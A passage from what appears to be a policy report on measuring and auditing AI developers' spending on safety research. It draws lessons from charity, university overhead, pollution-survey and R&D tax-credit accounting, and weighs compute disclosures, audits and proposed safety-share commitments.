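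If the letter fails any test, the charity must count the whole cost as fundraising, including the paragraphs about strokes. If it passes, the charity can split the shared cost by any reasonable method. Suppose printing and postage cost $100,000. If 60% of the lines are about strokes, splitting the cost by lines of text assigns $60,000 to programmes. If a leaflet about strokes and an appeal for money would each have cost $80,000 alone, splitting the cost in proportion to those amounts assigns $50,000 to programmes. The charity must also disclose the total it divided.

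Many charities have published implausible figures for their fundraising costs. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* reports that 37% of charities with at least $50,000 in private gifts in 2000 reported no fundraising costs. So did more than 18% of those that raised $5 million or more. Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006) found in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* that at least some of these zeros were misreported. Charities were more likely to report a zero when their donations or their managers' pay depended on the programme-spending ratio.

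A later paper, *Misreporting Fundraising*, compared the reports that states collect on telemarketing campaigns with the same charities' Form 990s, and found that 74% of the filings did not report telemarketing costs properly. Charities commonly reported only the net proceeds. If callers raise $1 million and keep $600,000 as their fee, the charity should report $1 million of gifts and $600,000 of fundraising costs, but some charities would report $400,000 of gifts and no costs. Small charities and those with less accounting skill made this error more often, so ignorance probably explains at least part of the problem.

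Staff costs are another weak point. Urban Institute and Indiana University researchers studied nine charities in detail and found that only one used timesheets, which it had adopted at its auditor's urging. The others assigned most employees wholly to one category. For the remaining employees, one or two people decided at the end of the year how their colleagues had spent their time. The researchers warned that the ratios are very sensitive to these decisions because salaries make up so much of a charity's spending.

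AI developers could use a similar test for mixed work, counting a training run as capability work unless it passed the test. But charities had a test and still published poor figures. The telemarketing errors were discovered because the states had a second record of the same campaigns. A cloud company's bills could provide a second record of a developer's total computing, although they would not show what each job was for.

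### Research grants

When a US federal agency funds research at a university, it usually pays the direct costs of the project and adds a percentage for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. Each university negotiates its percentage with the government, using audited figures for its past overheads:

negotiated rate = overheads that support research ÷ the cost base

The cost base is the direct cost of research minus certain items, such as major equipment and most of the money the university passes on to other institutions. *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a policy brief from the think tank IFP, gives the example of a project with $1 million in direct costs, of which $275,000 is excluded, at a university with a 60% rate. The university receives 60% of $725,000, or $435,000, so its effective rate is 43.5% of all direct costs.

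The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix III to Part 200* (2018) sets out how universities should calculate the overheads that support research. They must divide the cost of a shared building by floor area, and the cost of a shared room by staff numbers or salaries, unless they can justify another base. They must also allocate the main cost pools in order, starting with depreciation, then interest, maintenance and general administration. This is the step-down method, with the order fixed so that universities can't choose the one that pays them most.

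Universities' negotiated indirect cost rates still range from 30% to 70%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026). Some of the variation reflects real differences in cost. GAO (2013), the US Congress's auditor, found that rates tended to be higher at private universities and in places with a high cost of living. In an older report, GAO warned that rates are a poor guide to which universities are efficient, because they also depend on the age of the buildings, the type of research and the accounting system.

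Other differences come from how the government applies the rules. Two departments negotiate the rates, each with its own group of universities. GAO's 1992 report *Federal Research* found that the Department of Health and Human Services had negotiated an average rate of about 50%, compared with 59% for the Defense Department. The Defense Department reimbursed all the allowable costs that universities claimed, while Health and Human Services negotiated limits. Differences in the universities' own costs may also explain part of the gap.

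A cap can hide differences in universities' administrative costs. Since 1991 the government has limited the administrative part of a university's rate to 26%, so a university with administrative costs of 28% and one with 40% both receive 26%. The cap does not apply to companies. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates & Recovery* (2026), a report commissioned by two university associations, cites the cap as a reason why universities probably recover less of their actual overheads than companies do.

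The choice of cost base has an even larger effect. *Indirect Cost Recovery in US Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) studied more than 350 institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research. Negotiated rates averaged 58%, but NIH's payments for overheads averaged 42% of direct costs and varied little among institutions. Negotiated rates have also risen for decades, while effective rates have stayed at about 40%. IFP suggests that a growing share of direct costs may have fallen outside the base. If a university spends $40 on overheads for every $100 of direct costs, its rate is 50% when the base covers $80 of the $100, and 62.5% when it covers $64.

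Universities must also show how their researchers divide their time, a practice called effort reporting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compensation—personal services* (2026) requires records that reflect the work people actually did and cover all of their paid activities. Budget estimates are not enough, although a university may use them temporarily and correct them later. The records may use percentages and do not have to be precise, because teaching, research and administration are "often inextricably intermingled in an academic setting". Safety and capability work are similarly intermingled when one researcher does both.

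State governments can also use random moment sampling, in which they ask employees at random times what they are doing. The sample must cover all the relevant staff and the whole period. If an AI developer asked 2,000 such questions and 20% of the answers were "safety", it would know the true share of staff time to within about two percentage points, provided people answered honestly. Staff would not have to remember how long tasks took, which people did badly in the experiments on time estimates, but they would still need to know whether a task counted as safety.

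The best evidence that common rules help comes from the Cost Accounting Standards, which the US government extended to universities in 1996. The standards require a university to classify similar costs the same way every time. Universities with at least $25 million in federal awards also had to file a statement of their methods, according to UMBC's *Disclosure Statement Information for Cost Accounting Practices*. Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* (2026) reports research by Anthony Le and colleagues, who found that universities allocated costs more consistently across projects and over time once the standards applied. The cost of research also fell, with no visible change in the number of publications or patents. Le thinks this happened mainly because NIH could use the better information to choose among applications.

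It is easier to make cost allocation consistent within a university than comparable between universities. AI developers have achieved neither, but if they published their methods, readers could at least see when a safety share rose because the allocation rule changed.

### The dispute over a flat 15% rate

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay every institution 15% for indirect costs instead of the negotiated rate. The Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation announced similar policies. An institution that receives $40 for indirect costs with every $100 of direct costs would receive $15 instead, which would cut its total from $140 to $115, or by 18%. IFP estimates that most institutions would lose 15 to 20% of their NIH funding.

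A district court blocked the NIH policy in March 2025, and an appeals court upheld the final ruling on 5 January 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NIH Indirect Costs*. FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) reports that the government chose not to take the case to the Supreme Court. Congress also barred the 15% policies in its funding laws for 2026.

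In early December 2026 universities still had their negotiated rates, but these were still in dispute. Zhang (2026), in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*, describes a proposed rule that would keep the negotiations but tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal". It would also stop universities from charging some costs, such as journal subscriptions, without permission. According to Knott (2026), in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, the White House could not finalize the rule before mid-December, but other agencies were proposing similar rules. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026), by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, reports that the Senate's funding bills for 2027, which Congress had not yet passed, would keep the rates negotiated for 2024.

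A flat rate is appealing for comparison because it removes any advantage from an elaborate calculation of overheads. The system began with a flat rate. During the Second World War, the government paid universities 50% of the salaries on its research contracts to cover overheads, which was too much for some and too little for others. This mismatch is a serious fault when the rate determines what a university receives, but it would matter much less in a published safety figure, because no developer would lose money if the rate were lower than its real overheads. A flat rate would also leave safety's share of spending unchanged, as would any single overhead rate charged on all direct costs.

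### Pollution abatement surveys

The US Census Bureau ran the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey, which asked manufacturers about their spending on pollution control, every year but one from 1973 to 1994. The Environmental Protection Agency paid for another survey covering 1999 and a redesigned one covering 2005. Ross, Gallaher and colleagues (2014), in *PACE Survey*, call the survey the only comprehensive source of what pollution control actually costs in the United States.

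A chimney filter is easier to count than a cleaner production process, because a factory would buy the filter only to reduce pollution. The survey covered spending whose main purpose was to protect the environment, and asked only for the extra cost. A factory was not supposed to count an investment that would have paid for itself anyway, even if it also reduced pollution.

Suppose a car maker buys a low-fume paint line for $10 million. If an ordinary line would have cost $9 million, the company should report the $1 million difference. It has an invoice for the $10 million but must estimate the $9 million, and a 5% error in that estimate would change the reported figure to $550,000 or $1.45 million. If nobody makes the ordinary line any more, the company can't get a quote for one. The incremental cost of safety in a training run is calculated the same way.

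Many economists doubted that companies could answer such questions. The White House budget office had the same doubt when it reviewed the 1999 survey, according to *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by US Manufacturing* (2014). *The Pace of PACE at the Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) calls the survey's aim simple enough but interpreting and carrying it out "a formidable challenge". Before the 2005 redesign, an economist and an engineer visited four plants, including a paper mill and a steelworks, to find out what cost records such plants kept.

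Researchers also compared the survey answers with factories' total costs. If a factory's answers are complete, each extra $1 of pollution spending it reports should raise its total costs by about $1. Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), in *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, studied 55 steel mills and found that total costs rose by $10 to $11 for each extra $1 reported. The rest was hidden in other accounts, for example as extra labour. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2001), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, studied a wider range of industries and concluded that the reported figures might be too high. Experts with data from individual plants therefore disagreed on whether the survey overstated or understated the true cost.

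The survey's questions also changed. *A Change of PACE* (Becker and Shadbegian, 2004) compared the 1994 and 1999 surveys, and the EPA now warns that the differences make it very difficult to follow spending over time. A regulator that kept improving its definition of AI safety spending would face the same trade-off between better questions and figures that can be compared across years.

The Census Bureau keeps individual answers confidential, so a factory could not improve its reputation by reporting a high figure, but the answers were still unreliable. AI developers might give equally unreliable answers about the extra cost of safety in a training run, even if none of them meant to mislead.

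### Research statistics and tax credits

Governments measure research and development (R&D) using the *Frascati Manual*, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, first published in 1963 and last revised in 2015. To count as R&D, work has to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible to transfer or reproduce. The manual decides many doubtful cases by the work's main purpose. For example, work to make technical improvements to a product counts as R&D, but work to get production running smoothly once the design is largely settled does not.

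A company that follows the manual adds a share of its overheads, such as administration, security and electricity, to the direct cost of R&D. The share is proportional to how much the overheads support research, but the manual does not prescribe one allocation base for every company. The overheads include the salaries of support staff, whom the company does not count as research staff.

Under the manual's unusual rule for equipment, companies report the full price in the year they buy it and leave out depreciation. A developer that rented chips for four years at $1 billion a year would report $1 billion each year, while one that bought the same chips for $4 billion would report all of it in the first year. Anyone who used this rule for safety spending would have to compare averages over several years.

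R&D totals have been unreliable even with a shared manual. In 2022 the UK's Office for National Statistics raised its estimate of business R&D in 2020 from about £27 billion to about £43 billion, though the definition of R&D had not changed. Companies' tax claims had suggested that its survey was missing a great deal of research, and the main cause turned out to be poor coverage of small companies. AI has few large developers, so a regulator could ask all of them, but it could still miss subsidiaries or outside contractors.

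The US research tax credit, by contrast, excludes overheads. A company can claim for the wages of people who do, supervise or directly support research, as well as supplies, rented computing and part of what it pays outside researchers. It can't claim for general administration or the depreciation of its own equipment. This makes the claim easier to check, but it means a developer can count the cost of its chips only if it rents them.

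The credit also has a simple rule for staff with mixed duties. If an employee spends at least 80% of their time on qualifying work, the company can claim all of their wages. Otherwise, it can claim only the qualifying part. Few people can estimate their time to within one percentage point, but for someone who earns $500,000, moving from 79% to 80% raises the wages the company can claim from $395,000 to $500,000.

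The 80% rule would also overstate safety work, because it rounds only upwards. In the earlier example, 100 safety staff spent 80% of their time on safety and 900 others spent 5%, which is equivalent to 125 people working on safety full-time. The rule would count all 100 safety staff in full and add 45 for the others, giving 145. A fairer version would also count people below 20% as zero. That would give 100, the same as assigning staff by team, so it would save work without making the total more accurate.

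The tax rules also include a fixed split for some joint costs. Software that a company builds mainly for its own use faces stricter conditions than software for customers, and some software serves both. If the company can't separate the two parts, and outsiders will account for at least 10% of the use, it can treat 25% of the shared part's research cost as spending on software for customers. Nobody could prove that 25% is the right figure, but every company uses the same one, so none can gain by choosing its own.

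Tax authorities can demand records and payment. In *Little Sandy Coal*, the US Tax Court in 2021 and an appeals court in 2023 rejected a shipbuilder's claim for a research tax credit because it had not documented how much of its employees' work was experimentation. Such checks don't prevent all incorrect claims. After investigating a random sample of claims, the UK tax authority estimated that error and fraud made up about 17% of the value of research tax relief for 2020–21, and about a quarter among small companies.

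### Definitions, audits and incentives compared

| Field | Definition of what counts | Who checks | Reason to misreport | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charities | Three categories, with tests for joint activities | The charity's own auditor, if it has one; regulators occasionally | Low fundraising costs attract donors | Many implausible zeros |
| Research grants | Detailed rules on pools, bases and records | Government negotiators and auditors | A higher rate brings more money | Consistent methods, but rates still differ for many reasons |
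| Pollution surveys | Extra cost of protecting the environment | Mainly the Census Bureau's staff | Weak | Researchers disagree about the direction of the error |
| R&D statistics | Five criteria and a purpose test | Statistical offices | Weak | Large revisions, at least in the UK |
| R&D tax credits | Detailed tests, with overheads left out | Tax authorities and courts | A larger claim cuts the company's tax | Checkable claims, with substantial error and fraud |

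Detailed definitions worked best where someone with access to the records enforced them. Charities and universities both divide the costs of staff time and shared buildings, and both gain from a favourable split, but a university risks losing money if an auditor rejects its method. Even the risk of losing money did not prevent abuse. Stanford's overhead rate rose from 58% in 1980 to 78% in 1991, and *Technically Allowed* (2019) describes the congressional inquiry that found controversial luxury expenses among the university's overheads.

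AI developers currently most resemble charities. They choose their own categories, publish a ratio that can improve their reputation, and face few outside checks. Their advantage over charities is their computing logs, which are much better evidence than a manager's memory of how colleagues spent the year. If developers agreed on a definition of safety and let auditors see the logs, their figures for traced computing could become at least as comparable with one another as universities' overhead figures are.

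The same auditors could help much less with mixed training runs, where the extra cost of safety is an estimate, like the extra cost of the cleaner paint line. The tax credit's fixed 25% avoids such estimates, but the resulting figure reflects a convention rather than what the company spent.

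## Publishing and auditing a comparable safety figure

Outsiders cannot see developers' computing logs. In November 2026 Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposed that developers report regularly on how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research, customers and other uses. Lifland calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Outside auditors would check them, ideally with government support. Lifland considers public release desirable but less necessary than the audit. A regulator could enforce a limit on capability research using confidential figures, but outsiders could not compare developers' safety work unless the figures were public.

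### From logs to a public report

A week later, Dean and Larsen turned the idea into a procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips.
2. Reviewers classify the jobs, and the company converts the chip-hours to a common unit.
3. The company estimates its idle computing.
4. It publishes the resulting split, for example every two weeks.
5. An outside auditor verifies the report.

In their invented example, the split is 64% for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 7% idle, with the rest going to customers.

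Each report would also describe the methods behind the split, the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and the estimated error rate. To let readers judge the classification, the company would describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used.

A sample of 30 is good at catching large errors. Suppose a tenth of the computing labelled as non-capability research really belongs to capability projects. The chance that the sample includes at least one of those projects is:

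1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

If only 2% of the computing is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45%. Publishing 26 reports a year would give readers many more opportunities to spot a mistake, but they would still have to recognise it from a short description. The sample also leaves out safety work that reviewers wrongly classed as capability, so a developer that wanted an accurate safety figure, and not just a reliable limit on capability research, would have to sample its capability projects too.

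Auditors would have to check the reported split and look for hidden computing, and both look feasible in principle. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future, partly because computing is measurable and only a few companies have much of it.

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then, but this is a forecast for a system nobody has built yet.

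An error of 6% would be tolerable for Dean and Larsen's purpose, which is to cap capability research at a level such as 15% of computing. If the error means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, still far below the 64% in the example. But a company that reported 4% for other research might be using between 0% and 10%, so the safety figure would be almost useless. If the error instead means 6% of each category, the true figure would lie between about 3.8% and 4.2%. Anyone using these disclosures to compare safety work therefore needs a separate error estimate for the safety category.

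Misreporting could come from executives who lie, employees who hide work from their leaders, or honest misclassification. Dean and Larsen would have each report state explicitly that the company is not doing the things that worry them most. They expect chief executives and boards would then check their own records more carefully to avoid signing a false statement.

### A fuller layout

The disclosures cover computing only. In the invented company with $10,000 million of spending, safety research used $200 million of computing and $150 million of staff, so a report on computing alone would leave out 43% of the traced cost. It would also leave out the tools and security teams that safety researchers rely on. Because it would count chip-hours instead of money, nobody could reconcile it with the company's audited accounts.

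The layout below is this report's own way of combining the costing stages, not an existing standard or published proposal. It uses the same invented company and adds figures for the previous year.

| Line | Last year, restated ($m) | This year ($m) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, computing | 90 | 200 | Traced from job logs, priced at practical capacity |
| Safety research, staff | 110 | 150 | Traced from payroll |
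| Misuse classifiers | 60 | 200 | Traced from job logs |
| Tools and security used by safety | 80 | 132 | Apportioned by headcount |
| Work for both safety and capability | 400 | 750 | Reported whole, with a description |
| Unallocated | 600 | 1,100 | Idle computing and administration |
| Everything else | 3,660 | 7,468 | Total minus the lines above |
| Total | 5,000 | 10,000 | Audited accounts |

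Readers who disagree with a choice can undo it. Someone who doesn't regard classifiers as safety can leave out that line, and someone who distrusts headcount as an allocation base can drop the $132 million or, if the company publishes safety's share of chip-hours, recalculate it. The mixed work stays undivided, and a note gives any experimental estimate of its safety part.

The company then divides its safety figure by its total spending ($10,000 million this year and $5,000 million last year) and, separately, by its direct research spending ($5,200 million this year and $2,900 million last year). It may not switch to other totals when these become inconvenient.

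| Numerator | Denominator | Last year, restated | This year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced safety research | All spending | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Traced safety research | Direct research spending | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Traced safety research and all mixed work | All spending | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Traced safety research and all mixed work | Direct research spending | 20.7% | 21.2% |

Spending on traced safety research rose by 75%, from $200 million to $350 million, but its share of both totals fell because the company grew faster. Readers would miss part of this if they saw only the dollar amounts or only the shares.

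The restated column keeps readers from mistaking a change in the rules for a change in the work. Suppose the company originally reported $300 million for last year because it counted the $100 million cost of staff with mixed duties as safety spending. Without the restatement, spending on safety research would appear to have grown by 17% instead of 75%.

The two kinds of report could run on different schedules. A company can produce a computing split from its logs every two weeks, but it would have little reason to recalculate the use of its security team that often. It could publish the full layout once a year, after its auditor has checked the total.

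### Where a developer could publish it

Dean and Larsen want developers to publish through a channel with penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the documents that California already requires under SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how the developer applies industry standards and sets risk thresholds. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains that the developer must also update the framework every year and report its assessments of catastrophic risks to the state.

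SB 53 doesn't require developers to describe their spending or how they divide their computing, but they could do so voluntarily. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. The law's wider value may be as a model for other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach where companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies verify the claims, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

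Securities filings carry more legal weight, since a company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. The filing does not divide the rest between safety and capability. Gan quotes Anthropic's explanation that it assesses its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

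The SEC can ask a company for more information before a share sale. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) say it should ask how many tokens Anthropic processes, what each costs, and how much of the contracted computing is in use. They point out that oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average price and average production cost under common definitions. The SEC could define a safety cost in the same way, but it would first have to decide that investors need that figure.

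Strauss and O'Reilly also describe a change that would affect any comparison over time. Anthropic used to buy mainly cloud services and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time. The recorded cost of a chip-hour could therefore change even if safety researchers ran the same experiments on the same chips.

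A new American accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will require public companies to disclose how much of each main expense line is employee pay, as well as depreciation, amortisation and inventory purchases, according to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)*. Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard* reports that the requirement starts with financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, and a year later for quarterly reports. A company whose year ends in December will first apply it to its 2027 accounts. RSM's *Disaggregation of income statement expenses* notes that private companies are exempt but advises those planning to sell shares to prepare.

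If a developer reports a research and development line, the standard will show how much of that line is pay, which outsiders can't work out from Anthropic's current figures. But it will not separate safety researchers' pay from that of their colleagues. Rented computing is not one of the required categories, and Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* confirms that companies can keep their existing expense lines.

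Outside auditors may soon have access to six of the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. As Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports, they have since agreed to do the following by 31 December:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
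- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work. Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much computing should go to safety research. The auditors will assess safety controls, so a company would have to expand the scope of the audit for them to check a safety figure.

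| Channel | Covers private developers | Research pay | Computing by use | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Yes, if large | No | No | No routine audit |
| Securities filing | Only once they file to sell shares | Not separately | Partly, in Anthropic's case | Financial auditor, for annual accounts |
| ASU 2024-03 | No | Yes, from 2027 | No | Financial auditor |
| White House accord | Six signatories, public or private | No | No | Safety auditor, with no deadline to finish |

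The best available option is probably an annual safety account checked by two auditors. The company's financial auditor would reconcile it with total spending, and a safety auditor would check how jobs are classified. The financial auditor knows how to test payrolls and invoices but may not be able to tell whether an experiment on honesty also improves a model's reasoning. The safety auditor is better able to judge the experiment but may not know how to test the financial records.

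Safety auditors also need money and access. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of an AI verification meeting, describes outside evaluators who have tight budgets and can see little of how developers build their models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits that the evaluation group METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The inquiry used $400,000 of tokens. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone need not make an auditor useless, but financial auditors work under professional rules and licences that AI verifiers mostly lack.

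### What people want a safety share for

Some people want safety spending measured as a share so that they can hold companies to a commitment. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) proposes that developers promise to devote a quarter of their computing to safety once models reach that score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. ptd puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and expects AI that outperforms top human experts at around 210.

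The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The trigger of 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl with the worst AI attack so far, on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026. Chernobyl caused about $700 billion of damage, and ptd puts the damage from the Binance attack at $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles with every five points, the 36 points from 169 to 205 multiply it by about 147, which would raise the Binance figure to between $440 billion and $880 billion. ptd calls the doubling assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate".

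The nuclear comparison is weak as well. A plant's safety spending pays for physical equipment that regulators can inspect, and safety's share of a plant's capital costs doesn't imply a similar share of an AI developer's computing. But ptd makes a more modest case for the number, as a compromise that companies might accept and that would set a precedent for stricter rules. ptd also considers 25% too low for such capable models.

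Any commitment like this must state what its percentage is a share of. In Dean and Larsen's example, a quarter of research computing is only 17% of all computing. The percentage's effect also depends on the rules that accompany it. The AI Futures Project gives 25% as an example of a minimum for published safety research, alongside a minimum of 70% for customers. Together, these minimums would leave at most 5% for capability research, so much of the slowdown in that research would come from the customer minimum.

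Gan asks where extra computing for safety should come from. Gan's model starts with a developer that gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It assumes a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during an 18-month period of rapid progress. A regulator can move computing into safety research, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period. The table shows three policies that leave capability research at 50%.

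| Policy | Safety's share of computing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share, paid for by customers | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| High share early, paid for by customers | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |

The last two policies cost customers the same. The early one works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the later risk, and because computing is scarcer then, so customers give up less. The percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. But the result shows a weakness in any single year's share. Late in the period, a developer that followed the best of these policies would report 5%, the same as one that had never done anything extra.

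Whether a developer should also take computing from capability research depends partly on how much that research uses. Gan finds that if it uses more than about 64% of all computing, it is the cheaper source of extra safety work, however much of the freed capacity customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and ordinary internal use, so the research share could be above or below 64%. A verified breakdown of the spending would show which.

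Gan's results also support reporting mixed work on a separate line. In Gan's main case, when the share is fixed in advance, not knowing whether safety research also advances capability can raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether it does would remove the entire increase.

### Objections to safety targets

A target gives companies a reason to relabel their work. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company could report either 5.9% or 33% from the same logs, so it could meet a 25% target without changing which jobs it ran.

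The fuller layout makes relabelling easier to see. If the invented company moved $400 million from mixed work to safety, the mixed line would fall by the same amount and the company would have to restate the previous year. The AI Futures Project's rule counts only research that a company publishes, so it requires much less judgment but covers less of the work. Under either approach, a company could still choose projects because they count towards a spending target, so it would be sensible to publish figures for a few years before setting a target.

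Companies may also object that disclosure reveals their strategy. The worry is reasonable for a split published every two weeks, because competitors could infer from a sudden rise in capability research that a large training run had begun. Descriptions of safety projects could help attackers if the descriptions revealed weaknesses in a model's safeguards. An annual total for safety research would reveal much less.

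SB 53 already has a way to handle such conflicts. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe and justify the removal as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. Auditors could see the details while the public sees totals. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, engineers are also working on confidential auditing, which would not require a developer to share its models with the auditor. With these protections, secrecy is a good reason to delay or shorten some reports, but a poor reason to withhold a yearly safety figure.

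The hardest objection to answer is that safety spending doesn't measure how safe a developer's models are. Some of the most useful work is cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a large developer could test a model for dangerous abilities for about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train GPT-6. If the invented company cancelled $25 million of such tests, its traced share of all spending would fall only from 3.5% to 3.25%, but it might no longer know whether its models were dangerous.

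Extra money may also buy less and less. Gan assumes that half of a developer's normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% would speed up learning by only 21%, and raising it to 14.8% would speed it up by 36%. The formula is an assumption, but few researchers would expect knowledge to double when the number of chips does.

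A safety figure can show whether a company is devoting the resources it promised to safety, such as those OpenAI promised its superalignment team, but it can't be used to rank developers by how safe their models are.
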